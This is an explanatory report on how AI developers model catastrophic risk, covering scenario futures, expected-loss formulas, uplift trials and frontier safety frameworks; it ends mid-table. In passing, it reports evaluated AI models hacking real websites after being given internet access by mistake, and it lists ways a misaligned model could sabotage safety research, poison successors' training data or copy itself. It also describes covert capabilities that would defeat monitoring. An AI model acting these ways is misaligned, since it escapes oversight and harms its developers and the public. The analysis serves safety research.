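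Choosing the robust policy gives up 30 points in the future that the planner thinks most likely, and the policy is robust only across the futures in the table. If job losses came during a fiscal crisis, the government might be unable to afford longer benefits. Anthropic says the response would then have to rely on measures that need no new spending, such as regulation or compulsory private insurance. A planner can recover some of those points by starting with the benefits, preparing a basic income in advance and agreeing what evidence would justify the switch, but only if people can tell in time which future they are in.

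### When the futures look alike

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three possible futures for alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. In the optimistic case, existing methods are largely sufficient, and the company might turn to problems such as automation and shifts in international power. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is possible but enough scientific work can prevent it, so the company would look for safer ways to train models. In the pessimistic case, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and the company would gather evidence of this and warn others.

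The company chose a "portfolio" of research that would be useful in each case. It put the most weight on the intermediate case because safety research could make the biggest difference there, not because it was the most likely. Even if a pessimistic world were quite probable, it could justify little work on new training methods, since none of them would succeed.

A pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. Oil companies could watch the price of oil to tell which future was unfolding, but an AI developer would expect to see a well-behaved model in either world. In 2023, Anthropic dealt with this by assuming that it might be in the pessimistic case unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not.

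*Core views* does not say which case is most likely, and Anthropic staff have since given different answers. Jan Leike, who works on alignment there, argued in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He said elsewhere that solvable doesn't mean solved, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. His colleague Evan Hubinger is less confident, writing in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the difficulty could still be on the scale of the Apollo programme and that little evidence has arrived to rule this out. On the 2023 scale, both seem to describe the intermediate case, with Leike nearer the easy end, but these are personal views.

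Anthropic's formal risk documents don't settle the matter either. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, the company clarified that some of the risk statements covered only failures like those it had found in that model, not all future alignment risks.

### Which futures get written

A set of futures can mislead because of what it leaves out. Even in Korinek and colleagues' modest future, the share of tasks done with AI nearly triples between mid-2026 and 2030. All three futures therefore include growing use of the kind of product Anthropic sells. None includes AI stalling or investors losing faith and abandoning half-built data centres.

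The model also can't show how unemployed people cut their spending, which puts others out of work. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) criticises this gap, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge it. The gap probably makes the extreme future look richer than it would be.

Across the three futures, more powerful AI also always comes with more disruption. A classical planner would vary the two separately, and would therefore include the especially awkward case of AI that replaces many workers but makes the economy only a little richer. Korinek and colleagues discuss this case, in which compensating workers would use up most of the gains, but it isn't one of their three main futures. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, come closer to the classical method.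 They combine different assumptions about productivity growth, inequality, job displacement and capital's share of income, and work out how each combination would affect federal debt.

Anthropic published a scenario with nearly 18% unemployment among office workers and professionals. A company that wanted only to reassure people would hardly publish that, so self-interest is too simple an explanation for Anthropic's choices. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some outside reviewers thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already understated the evidence.

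*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn et al., 2025), written at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five futures with two possible endings each. The futures differ mainly in whether AI research becomes automated or slows down, and in whether one actor dominates or several compete. They range from a plateau, in which AI settles into useful but narrow products, to a take-off that can end with AI systems seizing control.

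The team started with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the United States and China are in an escalating race. These give 512 combinations. The team then discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, often by ruling out a pair of answers. Ruling out one pair can remove 128 combinations, so a single mistaken judgement can wrongly eliminate up to a quarter of the total. For example, the team considered an arms race unrealistic unless AI had begun to automate AI research, but governments might race because they believe a breakthrough is near, even if they are wrong.

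The Centre for Future Generations also deliberately left out a scenario in which powerful models are freely downloadable but there is no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. That makes its scenarios a poor basis for deciding whether to restrict such models, since they show the dangers but not the case in which the models turn out fairly harmless. The think tank had kept people with direct industry ties out of its expert group to avoid commercial influence, but this did not prevent this kind of bias.

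Alternative futures also go out of date. In the plateau future, progress has flattened by late 2026, but by then OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical" for cyber risk. Progress could still stall later, but a planner would have to rewrite the plateau future before using it.

### Do better stories make better decisions?

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to imagine but less likely to come true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same break would follow. The second group gave the higher probability, even though the invasion and the break together could not be more likely than the break alone.

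Vivid detail could easily distort a reader's view of AI. In one ending of Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, bird-sized drones assassinate dozens of leaders within a day, and by 2196 only 220 million people remain. Each detail makes that exact future less probable but more memorable. *The future of AI* deliberately assigns no likelihoods to its endings, which avoids false precision but leaves readers to judge how likely each one is by how convincing it feels.

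Reading several scenarios gives some protection against believing one of them, but it can also lead people to overestimate how likely the scenarios are overall. Philip Tetlock, who studied political experts' forecasts over two decades, found that working through many scenarios could lead experts to give them probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found a benefit in 2013, reporting that students who had completed a scenario exercise were less swayed by the way a choice was worded. That finding does not show that scenario exercises help a company or a government make better decisions over ten years.

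Avin (2024) reviews ways to study global risks and considers workshops, scenarios and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools, because experts' predictions tend to be poor. He adds that the exercises have to be realistic and draw on data. The UK government's *The Futures Toolkit* points out that their impact often lies in new ideas and in bad ideas that people drop. This is part of why success is hard to measure, since a dropped idea leaves little to count. Shell is the usual example of success, but it is one company, and firms whose scenarios missed the next crisis have less reason to publicise them.

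A developer could cheaply gather better evidence of whether scenario exercises change its decisions. Before an exercise, managers would write down what they intend to do and how much they plan to spend on it. A year later, someone outside the planning team would check which of those decisions had changed and why.

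## Estimating how likely and how large a harm would be

A threat scenario becomes a risk model once someone estimates how often people would attempt it, how often they would succeed, and how much damage each success would do. A developer can then compare dangers or work out how much a safeguard would reduce them.

### From a scenario to a yearly loss

The simplest risk model needs three kinds of estimate. The frequency is the number of attempts in a year. The chance of success covers one step at a time, and counts only attempts that have already got through the earlier steps. The damage is the average loss from an attempt that succeeds, in dollars or in lives. The formula multiplies them:

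expected yearly loss = attempts per year × (chance of step 1 × chance of step 2 × …) × damage per success

To include uplift, a planner fills in the formula twice, once for attackers without the AI system and once for attackers who have it. The table shows both calculations for a smaller version of the attack on bank payments, using invented figures. In this example, criminals try 40 times a year, each success causes $2 billion in losses, and AI doubles their chances at the two middle steps.

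| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Get into a supplier's network | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Find an unknown flaw in the banks' software | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Turn the flaw into a working attack | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Lock the records before anyone intervenes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Successes per year | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Expected yearly loss | $160 million | $640 million |

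Two doublings make the attack four times as likely to succeed, so the banks should expect a success about every three years instead of every twelve or thirteen. If AI also made attempts so cheap that attackers tried twice as often, the expected loss would double again, to $1.28 billion. These losses are long-run averages. In most years the banks would lose nothing, and in a bad year they would lose $2 billion or more.

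Errors multiply in the same way. If the planner has overstated all four chances twofold, the true loss without AI is $10 million a year, and the estimate of $160 million is 16 times too high. Each error would look small on its own, because hardly anyone could tell a 10% chance from a 5% chance for a step nobody has observed. The comparison between the two columns is more reliable. If the planner makes the same mistakes in both, they cancel out, and AI still makes the expected loss four times as large.

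The steps may also depend on one another. For example, skilled groups might make a quarter of the attempts, with chances of 0.5 and 0.25 at the two middle steps, while everyone else's chances are 0.1 and 0.05. The averages over all attempts are still 0.2 and 0.1, and a planner who multiplies them gets 0.02. But the groups that find the flaw are mostly the skilled ones, who are also better at exploiting it. The true chance of completing both steps is therefore 0.035, which raises the expected loss without AI from $160 million to $280 million. The planner needs to estimate how often attackers who have already found the flaw go on to exploit it, which here is 0.175 rather than the 0.1 for attackers in general. Dependence can also lower the chance of success, for instance when a clumsy break-in alerts the guards and makes every later step harder.

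### Where the estimates come from

Older industries have several methods for organising such estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews these methods for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and shows how each could apply to AI.

A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards to its causes. Analysts use the chance of each basic cause to calculate the chance of the disaster, and the tree also shows the smallest combinations of failures that would cause it. Where a step needs several things to go wrong together, the analyst multiplies their chances. Where any one is enough, the analyst calculates the chance that at least one happens. For example, if criminals can enter the supplier's network by tricking an employee (0.2) or by using a stolen password (0.375), and the two are independent, the chance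 that at least one works is 0.2 + 0.375 − (0.2 × 0.375), or 0.5.

An event tree runs forwards from a single event and branches at each safeguard. It uses the chance that each safeguard works to calculate the probability of each ending. Say the criminals are already inside the banks' systems. An alarm stops them 80% of the time, and when it fails, backups restore payments within a day 70% of the time. The tree has three endings: no stoppage (80%), a stoppage of up to a day (14%) and a longer one (6%).

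In a Bayesian network, arrows connect each quantity to the others it affects. The analyst supplies the chance of each event under every combination of the things that influence it, and can then calculate the chance of the final harm and revise it as evidence arrives. A network for the bank attack could include the attackers' skill, with arrows to both middle steps, which would account for the dependence described above. The analyst could also use it to reason from effects back to causes. For example, if investigators learn that a group has found the flaw, the probability that the group is skilled rises from 25% to 62.5%.

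All three methods need numbers, but for AI there are few records to base them on. Structured expert elicitation turns specialists' judgements into a range for each quantity. In the common Delphi method, experts answer separately, read or discuss one another's reasons, and then answer again. Analysts often combine the ranges using a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value from each range, runs the formula, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible losses.

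### SaferAI's case and its model of cyberattacks

Most published assessments of AI risk measure what a model can do. Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability score is only an input to a risk model. For example, a high score at finding software flaws does not show how many criminals would use the AI model or how quickly a bank could recover from an attack.

They want developers to build scenarios and estimate risks together. A scenario can't help anyone decide whether a safeguard is worth adopting unless it includes numbers. Estimates made without scenarios may omit whole routes to harm. They also can't properly account for dependence between steps, because estimating how likely a step is given the one before requires knowing the order of the steps.

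SaferAI has tried this for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. The steps in each attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.

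The team first used past cases and intelligence on criminal groups to estimate the yearly loss with little or no use of AI. To link laboratory tests to real attacks, it then used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI able to solve a given task. Experts judged each step assuming the previous one had succeeded.

Collecting estimates from experts takes a lot of work. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine covered only one of the nine risk models, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. That model required up to 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other eight, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

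With the AI available in October 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine models, most for amateur phishing. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also attribute part of the fall to the language model's tendency to give narrower ranges than the original data supported. None of the four factors explained most of the change across the models.

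For the one attack that both human experts and the language model assessed, the experts' estimates of the increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times the language model's. That gap is larger than the fourfold uplift in the bank example, so a risk model built this way could not reliably detect such an uplift. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. The ranking of steps within one attack may be more useful, because defenders can use it to decide where to look first.

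### Measuring uplift with people

An uplift trial replaces some of this guesswork with measurement. Researchers give one group an AI system, leave another group without it, and compare how well the two groups do at part of a dangerous task.

Biology has had the most trials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which gave novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked only at a computer, and some problems took up to 13 hours. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, it asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus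 from synthetic DNA. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial that the AI company Reflection ran before releasing its Beam model.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon study in which people with a little technical training planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, in which participants attempted three chains of hacking tasks.

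| Study | Participants | Comparison group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices in a laboratory | Internet only | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI and 6.6% without, which is not a significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices at a computer | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Anthropic | 18 biologists, 12 of them with the model | Internet only | Significantly better protocols, though none was complete |
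| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 novices | Another AI model, Kimi K3 | No material uplift from either model, according to Reflection |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts planning on paper | Internet search | Material uplift for radiological attacks only |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people of differing skill | No AI | Mostly not significant; novices' completion rate rose by 18 percentage points on the easiest chain |

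The laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, and it does not establish the "no uplift" that a planner might enter in a risk model. Only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, their best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

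Participants in the laboratory had problems that a computer test would miss. The AI systems often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The computer test showed a real fourfold gain in correct answers, but nobody knows how many correct answers it takes to make a working virus, so the gain can't be used directly in the formula as the probability of completing a step. A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

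The choice of comparison group matters as much as the number of people. Everyone in the Beam trial had an AI system, so the trial could suggest whether Beam adds to the danger from Kimi K3, which was its purpose, but it can't show that neither model helps a novice. Amazon's result depends on a strict rule. An improvement had to be statistically significant, reach at least 10% of the scale, and appear both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an existing plan. AI improved the practical side of chemical plans when people revised them, but this didn't meet the rule. After the radiological result, Amazon changed the model's training and its content filters, and a repeat of the test no longer found material uplift.

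Uplift results can also go out of date quickly. RAND published its cyber trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that newer AI agents had solved all the same challenges, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people running the agents used simple instructions that required no hacking knowledge. Nobody was defending the target systems, so real attacks would be harder. Even so, a planner who had used the May result to estimate the risk of attacks in June would have badly underestimated novices' chances of success.

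### Whether the numbers help

Supporters of quantification say that using numbers helps people find exactly where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "low" may have very different odds in mind. If one gives a 20% chance of finding the flaw and the other gives 2%, they can argue about that step and look for evidence. Governments can also use numbers to compare AI with other hazards. Touzet and colleagues attribute part of the improvement in nuclear and aviation safety to risk modelling.

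That comparison is less favourable to AI than it first appears, partly because AI lacks nuclear power's record of past failures. Touzet and colleagues also found that all five industries they examined supplement probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events, such as a demonstration that a reactor will shut down safely after a particular fault. AI developers can't yet offer such guarantees, because nobody understands the inside of a trained model well enough, so they would have to rely on probabilities more than the industries that developed the methods do.

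The main objection to numerical estimates is false precision. When an event has never happened, an estimate of 0.1 is an opinion, but it looks like a measurement once it appears in a table. Touzet and colleagues accept much of this. They warn of "quantitative bias", the tendency to trust a claim because it is expressed as a number, and point out that standard statistics can mislead when attackers learn. A criminal whose first 100 phishing emails fail will write a better one next time, so assuming that every attempt is equally likely to succeed underestimates the chance of eventual success.

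*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives some direct evidence of how accurate experts' opinions are. Before Active Site's results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The median prediction was that 27% of the novices with AI would finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists, who know the laboratory work best, had a median of 40%. "Superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about many subjects, had a median of 16%. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain, but most people in the survey overestimated how well novices with AI would do. Errors of that size would quickly make an estimate that depends on several steps unreliable.

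The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but that figure alone hides wide disagreement, since the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. For an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, expected deaths would be 5 at the low end of that range and 1,000 at the high end.

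Yet the survey also illustrates the benefits that supporters of numerical estimates hope for. Among those who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and the range narrowed. Asked to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they put the outbreak risk at 0.7%, only about twice as high as before. One plausible reason is that the question also covered laboratory accidents, so novices accounted for only part of the risk. Answers such as "low" would not have shown how much the imagined trial changed their estimates.

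On this evidence, estimates of severe AI risk are more useful for comparing safeguards, or the same attack with and without AI, than for deciding whether a total risk is acceptable. This also limits what the public could learn from the total risk figure requested in the MIRI essay. The formula can't cover dangers nobody has imagined, because their steps can't be listed, so the figure would mostly reflect how worried a company's staff are. It could still help hold the company to account. If a company published 1% both before and after a serious breach, it would have to explain why its estimate hadn't changed.

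### Which developers publish probabilities

Anthropic mostly describes the likelihood of harm in words rather than numbers. With its safeguards in place, it rated the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" for Claude Mythos Preview. For Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, it called the risk "low, but still not negligible". The change in wording shows that the company's concern has grown, but not whether the risk has doubled or risen tenfold. Anthropic also has experts score how much a model helps them on a scale from 0 to 4, but these scores are not probabilities. Anthropic explains that the real-world risk depends on things that are hard to quantify, such as hands-on laboratory skill and access to materials.

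Verbal ratings can still change with the evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also retroactively made the same change to a rating from February after finding a gap in its safeguards, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders can also challenge the reasoning behind a rating. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its February claim that the risk from automated research was "very low".

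Meta also gives its ratings in words, such as "moderate or lower". OpenAI does estimate probabilities under its Frontier Governance Framework, but the levels it announces for its models, such as "Critical" for Astra, describe what a model can do.

Amazon has come closer to publishing probabilities. Gupta and colleagues report the specialists' average estimates of the chance of successfully delivering a weapon, using plans that people wrote or revised with the model's help before Amazon added the new safeguards. The averages were 7% for biological plans, 8% for nuclear, 11% for chemical and 23% for radiological. Where the technical and operational specialists differed, Gupta and colleagues used the lower average. These figures apply only if somebody attempts the plan. Gupta and colleagues did not set out to estimate how many people would try, and nobody can turn the percentages into a yearly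 risk without that number.

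## Capability thresholds and risk reports

Estimates this uncertain make poor triggers for action. A company that promised to stop once the yearly chance of a man-made pandemic passed 1% could argue for years about whether the chance was that high. Most developers instead tie their promises to what a model can do, which is easier to test. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Developers publish these thresholds in a policy called a frontier safety framework.

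### From a scenario to a commitment

In the bank scenario, the criminals' bottleneck was finding a flaw in shared software. A developer could commit that if a model can find and exploit such a flaw without expert help, the company will release it only with monitoring that catches people using it this way, and will stop work on the model if it can't build that monitoring. The company would then use the test designed for the bottleneck to determine whether the commitment applies.

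Such an "if-then" commitment is valuable because the company chooses the threshold before it has a finished model to sell. At that point, the company gives up little by setting a strict rule, and nobody is looking for an excuse to weaken it.

The test also has to give some warning before a model reaches a threshold, because the model can gain abilities after testing from better tools or more training. The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, called for a sixfold margin in the scale of training. The company then found that its methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. In October 2024 it began requiring itself to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under that rule, doubt about whether a model was far enough away could be enough to trigger safeguards, as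 happened in May 2025.

### Claude Opus 4

This threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon of mass destruction and use it. A model that reached it needed a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The model's system card gives an average score of 63% for those who had Opus 4 and 25% for those who had only the internet. Acquiring a weapon takes much more than a good plan, so this result did not show that the model had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic had ruled out the threshold for every earlier model and could not do so for Opus 4, so it released the model with ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, stayed at the lower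 level of protection.

Some of the protections made it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy. Others dealt with misuse by customers, and Anthropic lists six of these in its report on the safeguards. Classifiers, which are AI filters, scan conversations as they happen and block dangerous answers. Staff monitor conversations afterwards, control exemptions, pay outsiders who find ways around the filters, gather intelligence on likely attackers and fix weaknesses quickly.

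Filters of this kind also block some harmless questions, so Anthropic accepted a less useful product without proof of danger. This is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does, though two other facts complicate the case.

Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May, eight days before the release. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not require protection against were the most sophisticated ones working for a state. The change extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft by one of a few employees.

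From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's safety filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers for training. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody noticed. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

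When Anthropic found the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The result is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations. Anthropic says that finding the gap makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

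### The frameworks in force

Anthropic's policy has since changed a great deal. The table compares version 3.4 of the policy with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting. The table also refers to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent trust that helps oversee the company, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff.

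| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 2, 15 April 2025 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Harms covered | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; misalignment and automated AI research |
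| Thresholds | One for each harm | "High" and "Critical" for each harm | "Critical capability levels", with "tracked" levels in some areas |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | Senior leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
| What would stop training or release | Delay is compulsory only for a model that can automate AI research, and only in two situations | "High" models need safeguards before release. Work on a "Critical" model halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that are good enough | The company may hold back release or further development until safeguards are adequate |

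The lists of harms differ. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack, so a Claude model with the hacking ability that earned Astra its "Critical" rating would not cross any of the policy's thresholds. Anthropic filters hacking requests, as its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes, but it can loosen those filters without changing the policy.

Anthropic defines its thresholds in more detail than the table shows. A model reaches the novel weapons threshold if it can stand in for the rare experts a team would otherwise have to recruit. According to the policy's footnotes, the team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, the experts number in the hundreds worldwide, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

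A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold reached if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means that two years of progress happen in one. If developers normally triple their computing power each year and also triple how efficiently they use it, their effective scale grows ninefold in a year. At double speed, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

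Anthropic's two required delays apply only above this last threshold. In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor at that level has strong safeguards, and Anthropic must delay until its own are at least as good. Neither requirement applies if even one competitor at that level lacks strong safeguards. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

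Not all AI developers promise to halt development under specified conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight company policies with such conditions and twelve with rules on accountability. Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI appear only in the second list.

### What each company changed, and why

Anthropic made the largest retreat. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, separated what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and turned most of the stricter measures into recommendations. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if only careful developers pause, careless ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models.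 Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen.

In return, it must now publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, on which it publicly grades itself. If it justifies going ahead largely by the danger that rivals pose anyway, the board and the trust must both approve. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report.

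*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, narrowly sides with Anthropic because it considers honesty about limits better than a commitment nobody will keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding risk reports. That seems the more serious risk, because a competitor can copy the weaker promise in an afternoon, while a risk report takes months of work.

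OpenAI made its main changes in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, as Fortune reported. It may now release a model rated "High" if the safeguards are good enough. The old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the change is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, which it said it would handle through its usage rules. If it relaxes its requirements in response to a rival's release, it promises to say so publicly and to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

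OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as focusing more sharply on the most important risks and strengthening the requirements for reducing them. A critic's review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, finds the structure more sensible and welcomes the attention to misaligned models used inside the company. It also points out that the sections on safeguards hardly mention how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Without such a standard, two managers could both follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same filter that stops 95% of attempts.

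Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. In September 2025 it introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. Google DeepMind (2025) also clarified its definitions so that the strictest rules would apply to the gravest threats, and began to decide explicitly whether a risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 added the tracked levels and a higher security standard. A review of that version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), considers both improvements but calls the new governance section thin, because the company still relies on its own judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

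### How a risk report argues

A capability threshold is a yes-or-no test of one ability, so it can't show whether the safeguards work or how several moderate dangers add up. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much risk its current models pose. The developer states a conclusion, breaks it into claims that would together support it, and gives evidence for each, so that a reader who disagrees can find the claim that fails.

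Anthropic adopted risk reports because one of its capability thresholds had become hard to assess. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate AI research, but admitted that ruling this out had become harder and more subjective than it liked (Anthropic 2026, log of policy changes). It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, its new policy required regular risk reports.

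Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first full risk report, began its case on sabotage with expectations based on earlier models and training incentives, then turned to the results of alignment tests. METR (2026) was the outside reviewer for the section on automated research and, as described earlier, found the argument inadequate. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version, as well as a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR then updated its review in anticipation of changes to the public report, so in this case the format worked as intended.

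By August the argument about misalignment had become more formal. Anthropic divides the danger into three parts: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances ("context-dependent"). For each part,

risk = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

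The total is the sum of the three. Anthropic argues for each factor in words. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the argument, with harm in arbitrary units.

| | Chance | Harm | Share not prevented | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 1% | 100 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 10% | 20 | 10% | 0.2 |

The total is 0.8. Much of the case depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to plan and act without leaving signs in their reasoning or behaviour. If that claim is wrong, tests would be worse at detecting hidden misalignment, so the chances in the second and third rows might rise to 5% and 20%. Monitoring would also be worse, so the shares not prevented might rise to 90% and 50%. With these figures, this one error raises the total to 6.6, about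 eight times as large. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that strong covert capabilities are unlikely for now, but disputes the claim that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. The company lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as doing deliberately poor safety research, poisoning the training data of later models or copying itself elsewhere, and explains why each is unlikely. Mowshowitz replies that the eight dangers a company has prepared for are a poor guide to the ones it hasn't, just as a student's marks on questions seen in advance are a poor guide to how they will do in the exam.

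He also doubts that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved. One of its evaluations mistakenly gave models open internet access, and they hacked real websites three times. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This late discovery is the most damaging point in his critique, because the company relies on the assumption that a scheming model would slip up at least once and get caught.

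### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published a redacted version of its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covers the period up to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a guide for security specialists, counts four threat models, treating known and novel weapons separately.

| Threat model | Conclusion | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
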